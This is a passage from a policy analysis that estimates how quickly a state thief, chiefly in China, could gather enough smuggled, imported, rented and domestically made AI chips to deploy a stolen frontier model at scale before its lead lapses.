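A state could probably afford to buy a large share of this flow. At the prices in the Supermicro case, 40,000 H100e would cost about $700 million. Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be one and a half to two times as high, which would raise the cost to between $1.1 billion and $1.4 billion a month. At the late-2026 prices, it could be much higher.

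### Legal purchases

Legal sales depend on two governments, and they have rarely both been willing at the same time.

Nvidia sold large numbers of the H20, its slower chip for the Chinese market, until the US began requiring a licence for it in April 2025. By then, China had imported almost $18 billion worth over roughly 15 months, or about 220,000 H100e. That is about 100,000 H20s a month, or 15,000 H100e, though the H20s were more useful for inference than the H100e figure suggests. The US lifted the restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports.

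The same thing happened with the H200, which counts as one H100e. President Trump said in late 2025 that he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect, and officials began to consider applications case by case. A US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

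At the time, it was reasonable to expect China to import a large number of chips. One forecaster predicted that legally imported H200s would provide about 60% of the computing power China acquired in 2026, which would have been roughly 480,000 H100 equivalents.

Lohn testified on 30 April that, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, China hadn't bought any of the newly permitted chips. Lohn attributed this to Beijing's policy of supporting its own chipmakers even if that causes shortages. The US had licensed more buyers by July, but Li (2026) still described deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

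The first real shipments came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The US had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland and allowed shipments to Hong Kong. That was of limited use because Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run so many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

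By November, "several" large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US had approved ten buyers. If three to ten companies received 10,000 chips each, 30,000 to 100,000 H200s reached the mainland between August and October, or about 10,000 to 33,000 a month.

Nvidia's accounts support the upper part of this range for sales, though not necessarily for deliveries to the mainland. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $25,000 each, the H100 price implied by Epoch AI's smuggling cases, that would be 96,000 chips. H200s probably cost more, so the real number is likely lower.

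Then, on 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting import approval from Beijing. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, they would have cost only $4,000 each. Either Nvidia hasn't yet booked most of the revenue or the 600,000 figure is wrong.

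If the chips do exist, they matter more to a Chinese state thief than any monthly rate of acquiring chips, because they would add about a quarter to the computing power already in the mainland. No other thief could expect to gain so many at once. China's own import policy keeps them in Hong Kong, and the government could change that policy in a day if it wanted to run a stolen model badly enough. Moving and installing the chips would still take weeks or months, and 600,000 H200s would need more than 400 megawatts for the chips alone.

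### Renting chips in other countries

Renting used to be the easiest way for a Chinese company to get additional advanced chips. Since 2023, BIS has required a licence to export them to any company headquartered in China, even for use in another country, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. But a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips from a foreign data centre without a licence.

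Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies rented about 1 million H100e abroad, more than half of the stock he counted inside China. If they built up most of this capacity during 2024 and 2025, they added about 43,000 H100e a month, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling in 2025. A single large contract could have added far more. For example, Oracle was reportedly building a cluster for ByteDance in Southeast Asia that would reach about 600,000 H100e in 2026.

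Renting also saved time. The owner had already installed and powered the chips, so a customer could start using them as soon as the contract began.

A new American rule has largely closed this route since 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule controls the chips rather than the rental contract. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

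The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, counted across all data centres that share work over a network. That many could serve a model like Kimi K3 to nearly 3 million chat users, or run about 16,000 agents that each use 5 million tokens a day. That would be useful to an intelligence agency but far too little for wide deployment.

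Data centres that already served Chinese companies above this threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Chinese companies may therefore keep much of their rented capacity over the winter, and it isn't clear how much they will lose afterwards. The penalty matters less to an operator that doesn't plan to buy more American chips. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the government's claims about older contracts could be challenged.

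Suppliers have been more cautious than the deadline requires. Nvidia told its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Before the rule, according to Downing, Nvidia had started requiring its partners to get at least 51% of their overseas cloud business from non-Chinese customers. A new Chinese customer who needs tens of thousands of chips can now realistically rent close to none each month.

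If Chinese companies lost the chips they rent abroad, they would also have fewer chips inside China for a stolen model. Bringing even half of their foreign work home would take about 500,000 H100e, or more than a fifth of the mainland's stock.

### Stolen weights on someone else's machines

A thief would have reasons to avoid rented chips even without the new rule. The weights have to be on the server while the model is running, and the server's owner controls the machine, the network and the building. The owner also knows who is paying. If the theft has become public, the developer and the US government will be looking for large deployments of unknown models, and a cloud company that depends on Nvidia for its next chips has a strong reason to cooperate with them.

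Regulators are asking for more of this information too. Under the January rule for H200s, exporters must give the US government a list of remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries who will have access to the chips. *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a summary of that rule, adds that exporters must verify that customers' identities are checked and that transfers of model weights are limited. These conditions apply only to chips sold under the licences, but they could expose a thief who used those chips.

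Large foreign projects have been discovered before. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train AI models on Nvidia chips there. By June, the Wall Street Journal had reported the trip and Malaysia's government was looking into it, according to Fortune (2025). The engineers weren't using stolen weights, so their hosts had less reason to report them than the hosts of a stolen frontier model would.

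If the owner of the rented chips discovered the weights, the thief could lose access to all of them in a day, and the developer might recover evidence of how the theft happened. Rented chips could still help indirectly. A company could run its ordinary open-weight models on rented chips abroad and use the domestic chips this frees for the stolen model, whose weights would then never leave China.

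### Smaller buyers

Russia and Iran can use some of the same channels. According to Stan, one vendor in Shenzhen says he also sells Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians. Orders in this market are often small. One seller told the New York Times in 2024 that companies bought 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. If each agent used 5 million tokens a day, 2,000 H100s could run about 42,000 agents on a model like Kimi K3. A smaller state could buy that many chips in one order, but to get hundreds of thousands of H100e it would have to outbid Chinese companies for most of a year's smuggled supply.

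Criminal groups would have more trouble paying. Two thousand H200s at the October price would cost over $120 million, not including electricity or a building. Renting remains more practical for them, and the new rule does little to prevent small rentals. But a criminal group has even more reason than a state to worry about the owner finding the weights.

### Monthly rates

The table gives the flow to China as a whole. The smuggling ranges are 90% intervals divided by 12. The rental range is Zakaria's interval divided by the 24 months of 2024 and 2025. The other figures are rough calculations from reported sales and deliveries.

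| Channel | Period | H100e a month | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling, Epoch AI | 2025 | 40,000 | 16,000–107,000 |
| Smuggling, ChinaTalk | 2025 | 26,000 | 15,000–47,000 |
| Legal H20s | 2024 to April 2025 | 15,000 | Not estimated |
| Legal H200s reaching the mainland | August to October 2026 | 20,000 | 10,000–33,000 |
| Legal H200s, new shipments | Since mid-November 2026 | 0 | Up to 600,000 once, if Beijing admits the chips in Hong Kong |
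| New rentals abroad | 2024–2025 | 43,000 | 25,000–75,000 |
| New rentals abroad | Since 19 November 2026 | Close to 0 | Existing capacity may shrink after February 2027 |

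## How fast can domestic factories add chips?

China's factories now add more computing power each month than smugglers do. But a chip takes most of a year to go from bare silicon to a working server. A thief who ordered more chips on the day of the theft would probably get them after the model had lost its lead.

### From wafer to working server

A chip factory builds the circuits of many AI chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, does this for Huawei. Another company makes the memory, and a packaging firm joins it with the dies into one unit. Each of Huawei's current AI chips contains two processor dies.

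J.P. Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about six months to finish a wafer, and that packaging and assembly take two more. Huawei's 910C chip therefore takes about eight months to make, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. TSMC takes 90 to 100 days to finish wafers of the same class and 30 to 60 days for packaging, or four to five months in total.

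SMIC can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it uses older ones that have to print the finest layers in several passes. But TSMC also used older machines for its first chips of this class and was still much faster. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have too few good machines or a less efficient factory.

The eight-month figure is one bank's 2025 estimate for a chip that Huawei has since begun to replace. In its model of Huawei's production, Epoch AI assumes a five-month delay for the memory wafers. Both figures could be right, because different factories make the processors and the memory at the same time. An additional chip would then take eight months, unless Huawei has spare processors in stock. It may well have some, since SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make more processor dies in 2025 than Huawei could find memory for. If it does, five months is the better figure.

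The finished chips still have to be installed in servers and data centres. Huawei was mass-producing its 950PR chip in the first quarter of 2026, but its cloud service for clusters of 950 chips opened in China only on 30 September, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). That gap of six to nine months is probably longer than the delay for a repeat order, because Huawei was launching a new system and customers were already buying 950PR cards at the start of the year. Installing more of a familiar system should take one to three months.

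Chips ordered on the day of the theft would therefore go into use nine to 11 months later, or six to eight months later if Huawei had processors in stock. A released model's useful lead lasts about four to seven months, so the chips would arrive after it had ended in the first case and after most of it had passed in the second. They could still be of some use for a model stolen well before its release, which might stay ahead for 10 months or more.

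The order might not increase production. If the memory factories are already making all they can, a new order only moves the thief ahead of other customers. If the lead is short, the thief could use only chips that were already in production at the time of the theft. For example, if the lead is six months and installation takes two, the chips would have to be finished in the first four months.

A government could claim those chips quickly. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, doubled its shipments to ByteDance for the year to 100,000 chips, partly by handing over chips it had meant to use itself.

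### What Huawei makes in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100e, or about 73,000 a month. Nvidia will produce about four times as many chips, but because each is much faster, they amount to 23 million H100e. Huawei's output is less than 4% of that, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's ranges most favourable to Huawei.

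The estimate adds up the chips that Huawei could make with each source of memory. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory dies stacked right beside the processor. The H100e column below splits Epoch AI's total by counting each 950 chip as half an H100 and assigning the rest to the 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
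| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but the total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. Output is also less even than the monthly average suggests, since Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter. Many of the chips it finishes in December won't be running until 2027.

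The 950PR and 950DT have the same processor dies, but the 950DT can read 4 terabytes a second from memory and the 950PR only 1.6. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something like LPDDR, a cheaper kind of memory that Chinese factories could already make in quantity. The 950PR suits prefill, which depends mostly on computing speed. But memory speed limits decode, so a 950PR would generate output at only about 40% of a 950DT's speed.

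The total of 880,000 H100e therefore overstates how much of Huawei's production is available for decode (writing output). If an operator kept the 950PRs for prefill, the remaining chips would provide 500,000 H100e for decode, or about 42,000 a month. That rating understates how well they decode, because their combined memory speed equals that of about 800,000 H100s.

Huawei's chips also fall short of their ratings in practice. The 910C's H100e rating is nearly 80%, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to Huawei's software.

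### Why memory is the bottleneck

SMIC can probably make far more processors than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have the capacity to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. If Huawei had enough HBM for all the processors China's factories could make, it could produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

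J.P. Morgan was much less optimistic about SMIC, expecting Huawei to get only 800,000 to 850,000 large dies from Chinese factories in 2026. The Ascend 950 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would need about 1.2 million dies of that size, so on J.P. Morgan's figures Huawei would run out of processors before memory. The 1.2 million already accounts for the 950's dies being smaller than the 910C's.

Recent prices suggest that memory is the tighter limit. Reuters found that Huawei had raised the quoted price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), because of the cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 950PR, which probably contains no HBM, also went up by about 30% over the year, so HBM can't explain every increase. The American memory maker Micron expects the worldwide memory shortage to last beyond 2027 because new factories take so long to build, according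 to *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网.

China's best hope is CXMT, its largest memory maker. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the kind of memory in Nvidia's H200. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that only 20% to 30% of these chips work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. In tests they performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. CXMT expected to begin limited production by the end of December, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could follow in 2027.

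Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks optimistic. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. However, Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer, so some supply may be hidden. If none of those chips appeared in 2026, Huawei's output would fall to about 760,000 H100e.

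### After the stockpile

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American restrictions took effect at the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis expected this stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks some was left then, and assumes that Huawei will use up the rest in 2026. Production of the 910C would then nearly stop, and the chips that replace it would need either Chinese or smuggled memory.

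Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' forecast that the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM will rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. With a five-month delay between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it, the chips that Huawei finishes in 2027 will use memory from wafers that CXMT starts between August 2026 and July 2027. If production grows steadily between those year-end figures, that is nearly four times as many wafers as for the chips it finishes in 2026.

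If the share of memory chips that work stayed the same, Huawei could make roughly 600,000 to 900,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2027, depending on how much memory it put in each. Those would be equivalent to 300,000 to 450,000 H100e. Another 750,000 950PRs would bring the total to between 680,000 and 830,000 H100e, slightly less than in 2026. Output could be higher if CXMT wasted fewer memory chips. But on these figures, a thief in 2027 couldn't count on Chinese factories to deliver chips any faster than they do now.

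Epoch AI expects chips with Chinese HBM to provide just under 1 million H100e in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. It assumes Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% by then, as other Chinese chipmakers buy more.

New chips could raise these numbers. Huawei plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960 generation should be twice as fast as the 950. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that the first version will arrive three quarters earlier than planned.

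But an earlier launch doesn't mean Huawei can make many of them. Peddie adds that Huawei admits it can't keep up with demand. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will run largely on South Korean memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. A customer who has to find its own memory can't be sure when the chips will arrive.

Epoch AI calculates that in an optimistic scenario Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 1 to 1.5 million a month. One month's production would be enough to run at least 20 million agents on a model like Kimi K3. A model stolen that year would be much less likely to go out of date before the thief had enough chips to deploy it widely, unless frontier models needed much more compute to run by then.

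### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasts of Huawei's 2026 production range from 250,000 to 2 million chips. The H100e figures below for SemiAnalysis and McGuire use the same ratings as Epoch AI's.

| Forecast | Units in 2026 | H100e | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 | Only Chinese HBM is available |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 650,000 | Output grows from 400,000 chips in 2025 |
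| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 | Huawei also uses foreign HBM and slower memory |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 1.3 million | Output is double the median case |

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI almost agree about how many chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's total is much higher because it also includes 510,000 chips with foreign HBM and 750,000 with slower memory. SemiAnalysis mentioned the slower memory in September 2025 but considered it unsuitable for serving models at scale. Huawei has since built a separate chip for prefill that uses it.

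McGuire doesn't calculate the memory supply. The median case assumes that Huawei made 400,000 chips in 2025, which McGuire takes to be the highest public estimate, and that production grows to 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The high case doubles every figure to show that Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia. But SemiAnalysis had already estimated 2025 production at 805,000, and Epoch AI's later estimate is almost the same, so the high case's 800,000 for 2025, which was meant to be generous, now looks like the best estimate.

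Early estimates for 2024 were also too low. In July 2025 Epoch AI cited reports that Huawei had made 200,000 Ascend chips in 2024, but SemiAnalysis later counted 507,000. Much of the difference came from stocks of foreign processors and memory that outsiders discovered late. Today's forecasts could also be too low if Huawei has another hidden stock, though its recent price rises suggest that it has little memory to spare.

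Epoch AI's figure is the most useful of these for estimating how long a thief would need to build up enough chips, because it counts chips made with memory from every source. But it covers all the chips Huawei makes, and a thief would have to take them from customers such as ByteDance.

### Other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce, according to Epoch AI. If that share holds in 2026, Chinese chipmakers will make about 1.1 million H100e that year, or 92,000 a month. Companies other than Huawei will make about 220,000 of the year's total.

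Cambricon is the most important of Huawei's domestic rivals. It aims to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its more powerful 590 and 690 models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. The Chinese brokerage Guohai Securities puts the 690's speed at more than 700 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 70% of an H100's. If all 300,000 were 690s, they would add at least 210,000 H100e, nearly all of the amount left for Huawei's rivals.

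Cambricon will probably fall short of that. J.P. Morgan expected it to get 300,000 to 350,000 large dies from SMIC in 2026, and each Cambricon 690 uses two dies. If the 690 uses these large dies, the supply is enough for at most 175,000 chips, or about 120,000 H100e. Popa reports that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as its supply of chips tightened.

These companies also compete with Huawei for memory and for space in SMIC's factories, so if Cambricon makes more chips, Huawei may make fewer Ascends. A thief also might not bother to port the stolen model to the smaller makers' chips.

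### Electricity and data centres

Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI lists Huawei's 910C at 700 watts, the same as Nvidia's H100, though the 910C is slower. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei can match Nvidia's large systems only by using more silicon and more power, which it is willing to do for now.

Still, the total power needed is modest for a large country. If all of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 drew 700 watts each, they would need about 1 gigawatt, or just under 90 megawatts of new supply each month. Cooling and other equipment would add to this. McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation.

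Buildings don't seem to be the main constraint either. When McGuire wrote in December 2025, American cloud companies were spending seven times as much as Chinese ones on AI data centres. McGuire attributes the gap mainly to Chinese companies being unable to get enough chips to fill larger data centres. This is inferred from spending, not from a count of empty buildings, but it fits the reports of idle capacity in Chinese regions with cheap power. Individual sites can still run short of capacity, as Hong Kong has with its H200s.

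Assembling chips into large systems could cause more delay than supplying them with electricity. Huawei makes up for its slower chips by linking more of them together. Its current large system connects 384 chips across 16 racks, and the next one, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, connects up to 8,192. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing a 72-chip system, and Epoch AI expects the problems to be worse at Huawei's scale. A thief wouldn't need to wait for the largest systems, though, because a copy of a model like Kimi K3 can run on a few dozen chips.

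## Which takes longer, building the fleet or losing the lead?

A thief can draw on chips already in the country and on new ones that arrive each month. The build time depends on how much of each the thief can claim:

build time = (N − sF) ÷ (ar)

N is the number of H100e the thief needs, F is the number already in the country, and s is the share of F diverted to the stolen model. The number of H100e that come into service each month is r, and the thief's share of those is a. If sF is at least N, the thief needs no new chips.

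Nobody has published values for s and a, so the scenarios below are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that a Chinese state agency diverts 10% of the existing stock and claims 25% of the new chips. The second share is larger because new chips don't yet have users who would notice losing them.

The evidence for F and r is better. Official totals for mid-2026 put F at about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's production adds about 73,000 a month. Smuggling adds about 40,000, so r is about 113,000. This rate excludes China's smaller chipmakers, because the thief might never port the model to their chips. It also excludes legal imports and new rentals abroad, which have nearly stopped.

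r can be roughly checked against the official totals, which rose by about 99,000–135,000 H100e a month in the first half of 2026.

With these values, the agency gets 230,000 H100e at once and about 28,000 more each month.

### How long each fleet would take

The chat service for 100 million daily users needed 93,000 H100e at a cautious estimate of chip speed, or 26,000 if a model like Kimi K3 ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's own service. OpenAI's chip use supports the higher figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and split its computing power about equally between inference and research that year. It had around a billion users, so it used roughly 87,000 H100e for inference per 100 million users. The comparison is rough because some users ran coding agents and many didn't use the service every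 day.

The table also includes a service as large as OpenAI's, which would need about 870,000 H100e.

| Load | H100e needed | Months with no existing chips | Months with 10% of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 100 million users | 93,000 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 10 million agents, 5 million tokens a day each | 480,000 | 17 | 8.8 |
| A service the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 | 870,000 | 31 | 23 |
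| 10 million agents, one average coding session a day each | 1.2 million | 42 | 34 |
| 10 million agents, 5 million tokens a day each, at the cautious chip speed | 2.3 million | 81 | 73 |

These times can be compared with useful leads of four, eight and 12 months. Four months is Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models in early 2026, and the low end of the most reasonable range for a released model's lead.

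The eight-month figure comes from a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, which found the model about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results had put it level with American models only two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some with unpublished questions. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?* also gives eight months as the low end of its range for private benchmarks.

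A 12-month lead would require something more, such as an eight-month lag plus a theft four months before release. Twelve months is generous for a model that has already been released, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that even models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

With 10% of the stock, the agency would have enough chips to run the chat service on the first day, so any of these leads would be long enough. Building the fleet for agents that use 5 million tokens a day would take 8.8 months, which fits within a lead of 12 months but not one of four or eight. The three larger fleets would take two to six years to build, so the model would be long out of date before any of them was finished.

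If the agency started with no chips, the fleet for the chat service would be ready about three weeks before a four-month lead ended. None of the other fleets would be ready within a year.

### Adding the setup time

The one to two months of setup overlap with the wait for chips, so they don't change when the larger fleets are complete. But they delay the chat service, which already has all its chips, and two months would use up half of a four-month lead.

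CAISI's test suggests that a smaller deployment on Nvidia chips can be much quicker. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI was running it on rented H200s and B200s before the end of the month. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on a science test. A thief could do the same with a stolen model if its developer had published scores. Most unreleased models would have no published scores, so the thief would find it harder to tell whether a poor answer came from the model or from a mistake in the setup.

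### A fleet is useful before it is complete

An agency that wants 10 million agents and has chips for half of them can run 5 million. The comparison so far leaves this out because it assumes a fleet is worthless until its last chip arrives.

230,000 H100e could run about 4.8 million agents, each using 5 million tokens a day on a model like Kimi K3. The number of agents would grow to about 7.1 million after four months and 9.5 million after eight. An agency with an eight-month lead would fail the yes-or-no test, even though it would have run millions of agents for most of that time.

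American companies' experience also suggests that a fleet of this size is useful. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. OpenAI needed that compute for research and training as well as for serving users.

A fleet of this size would fit in about three large data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e, enough for about 1.7 million of the agents.

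A better measure is the total amount of computing the agency can do with the stolen model before the lead ends. One H100e running for a month provides one chip-month. If the lead lasts L months and setup takes no time, the total is:

chip-months = sFL + ½arL²

The first term is the contribution of the existing stock, which runs for the whole lead. The second is the contribution of new chips, of which the agency has none at the start and arL at the end, for an average of arL/2 over the L months.

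If setup takes u months, nothing runs until then, though chips keep arriving. The total becomes:

chip-months = sF(L − u) + ½ar(L² − u²)

| Useful lead | From existing stock | From new chips | Total | Total after two months' setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 920,000 | 226,000 | 1.15 million | 630,000 |
| 8 months | 1.84 million | 904,000 | 2.74 million | 2.23 million |
| 12 months | 2.76 million | 2.03 million | 4.79 million | 4.28 million |

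If the lead doubles, the existing stock of chips contributes twice as much and new chips contribute four times as much. The existing stock contributes more than new chips if the lead is shorter than about 16 months. The two contribute equally when L = 2sF ÷ (ar) = 460,000 ÷ 28,250 ≈ 16 months.

Within a four-month lead, the agency could do about 33% of the work that a complete fleet would have done if it had been ready on the day of the theft. This assumes two months for setup and agents that need 480,000 H100e. The share rises to 58% within eight months and 72% within 12. For the fleet of 1.2 million H100e, the shares are 13%, 23% and 30%.

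Setup time matters most when the lead is short. Two months of setup removes 45% of the work possible within a four-month lead, but only 11% within a 12-month lead.

#### Two reasons why new chips may matter less

The formula holds only if the agency can claim chips just before they enter service. If it can only claim chips that leave the factory or cross the border after the theft, it also has to install them, which takes one to three months. With a two-month delay, new chips would contribute about 57,000 chip-months within a four-month lead, a quarter of the 226,000 they would contribute without the delay. Within an eight-month lead, their contribution would fall by a little under half.

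The formula also counts every month of the lead equally. In practice the stolen model's advantage shrinks as better open-weight models come out, so a chip-month near the end of the lead is worth less than one at the beginning. Suppose that the advantage falls steadily from its full size on the day of the theft to nothing at the end of the lead. Weighting each month by the advantage that remains, and leaving out setup, gives:

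weighted chip-months = ½sFL + ⅙arL²

The contribution of existing chips falls by half, while the contribution of new chips falls by two-thirds because most of them arrive late. Existing chips then contribute more than new ones for any lead under about 24 months. Over an eight-month lead, new chips would provide only a quarter of the total value.

In reality, the stolen model's lead would shrink unevenly, because the best open-weight model stays the same for weeks or months and then improves suddenly when a new one comes out. But any decline in the lead makes chips that arrive later less valuable than those that arrive earlier.

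### Which inputs change the answer

The table below starts from a base case and changes one input at a time. In the base case, the workforce of 10 million agents needs 480,000 H100e, the lead lasts eight months and setup takes two months. The last column gives the work done during the lead as a share of what a complete fleet running since the day of the theft would have done.

| Input | Value | Months to get the chips | Share of the work done |
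|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | | 8.8 | 58% |
| Fleet needed | 260,000 H100e | 1.1 | 75% |
| | 1.2 million H100e | 34 | 23% |
| Usable stock | 1.15 million H100e | 13 | 40% |
| | 3.6 million H100e | 4.2 | 73% |
| Share of stock diverted | None | 17 | 22% |
| | 20% | 0.7 | 75% |
| New chips a month | 33,000 H100e | 30 | 42% |
| | 215,000 H100e | 4.7 | 70% |
| Share of new chips claimed | 10% | 22 | 45% |
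| | 50% | 4.4 | 71% |
| Setup time | Two weeks | 8.8 | 68% |
| | Six months | 8.8 | 22% |

The starting case takes 8.8 months, so changing almost any input would change whether the agency gets all its chips before an eight-month lead runs out. For a four-month lead, only the smaller fleet and the larger diversion would let it finish in time.

The share of work done is less sensitive. It never exceeds 75%, because two months of setup always take a quarter of the lead. The supply of new chips is the most uncertain measured input, but raising it from 33,000 to 215,000 a month raises the share only from 42% to 70%. The low supply figure combines SemiAnalysis' forecast for Huawei with the bottom of Epoch AI's range for smuggling. The high figure combines McGuire's high case with the top of Epoch AI's range.

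#### The size of the fleet

Estimates of the fleet needed vary the most. The 260,000 figure is for a model that needs as little compute to run as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the 1.2 million is for agents that each complete one long coding session a day on a model like Kimi K3. A thief could need fewer chips by improving the software. If the thief raised the output of each chip by 70%, as engineers did for V4 Pro on B200s in about six weeks, the 10 million agents would need only 282,000 H100e, which the agency would have in less than two months.

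On the other hand, the amount of use that counts as "wide" keeps rising. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. If the agency's own demand doubled every year, it would rise from 480,000 H100e to about 508,500 after one month. That increase of 28,500 is slightly more than the new chips the agency would receive, so it would never catch up, though it would run more agents every month.

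The thief would fall even further behind the American companies. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped enough of them in the third quarter of 2026 to equal the computing power of 2 million H100s. At that rate, Broadcom would ship enough computing power for the whole agent fleet in about three weeks.

#### How much the government will divert

The share of existing chips diverted is the input that affects the result most, and it has the least evidence behind it. Each extra percentage point gives the agency 23,000 H100e on the first day. In an eight-month lead, after two months of setup, those chips provide 138,000 chip-months. An extra percentage point of the new chips provides only about 34,000.

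A reluctant government that diverted 2% of the stock and claimed 10% of new chips would need more than three years to gather 480,000 H100e. It could do only 16% of the work within an eight-month lead, but it could run about 1.4 million agents as soon as setup was finished.

A government that diverted 20% of the country's existing chips and claimed half of the new ones would have almost all of the fleet immediately, and the rest before setup was finished. It would still need 13 months to reach 1.2 million H100e. So even a determined government probably couldn't run 10 million heavily used agents on a stolen model before the lead ended, unless it was willing to take half of the existing chips.

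If only half of the stock can run the model, diverting 10% of the total gives the agency 115,000 usable H100e instead of 230,000. If the stock has kept growing since June at the rate in the official figures, it could reach 3.6 million H100e by the end of 2026, and 10% of that would be 360,000.

#### New chips

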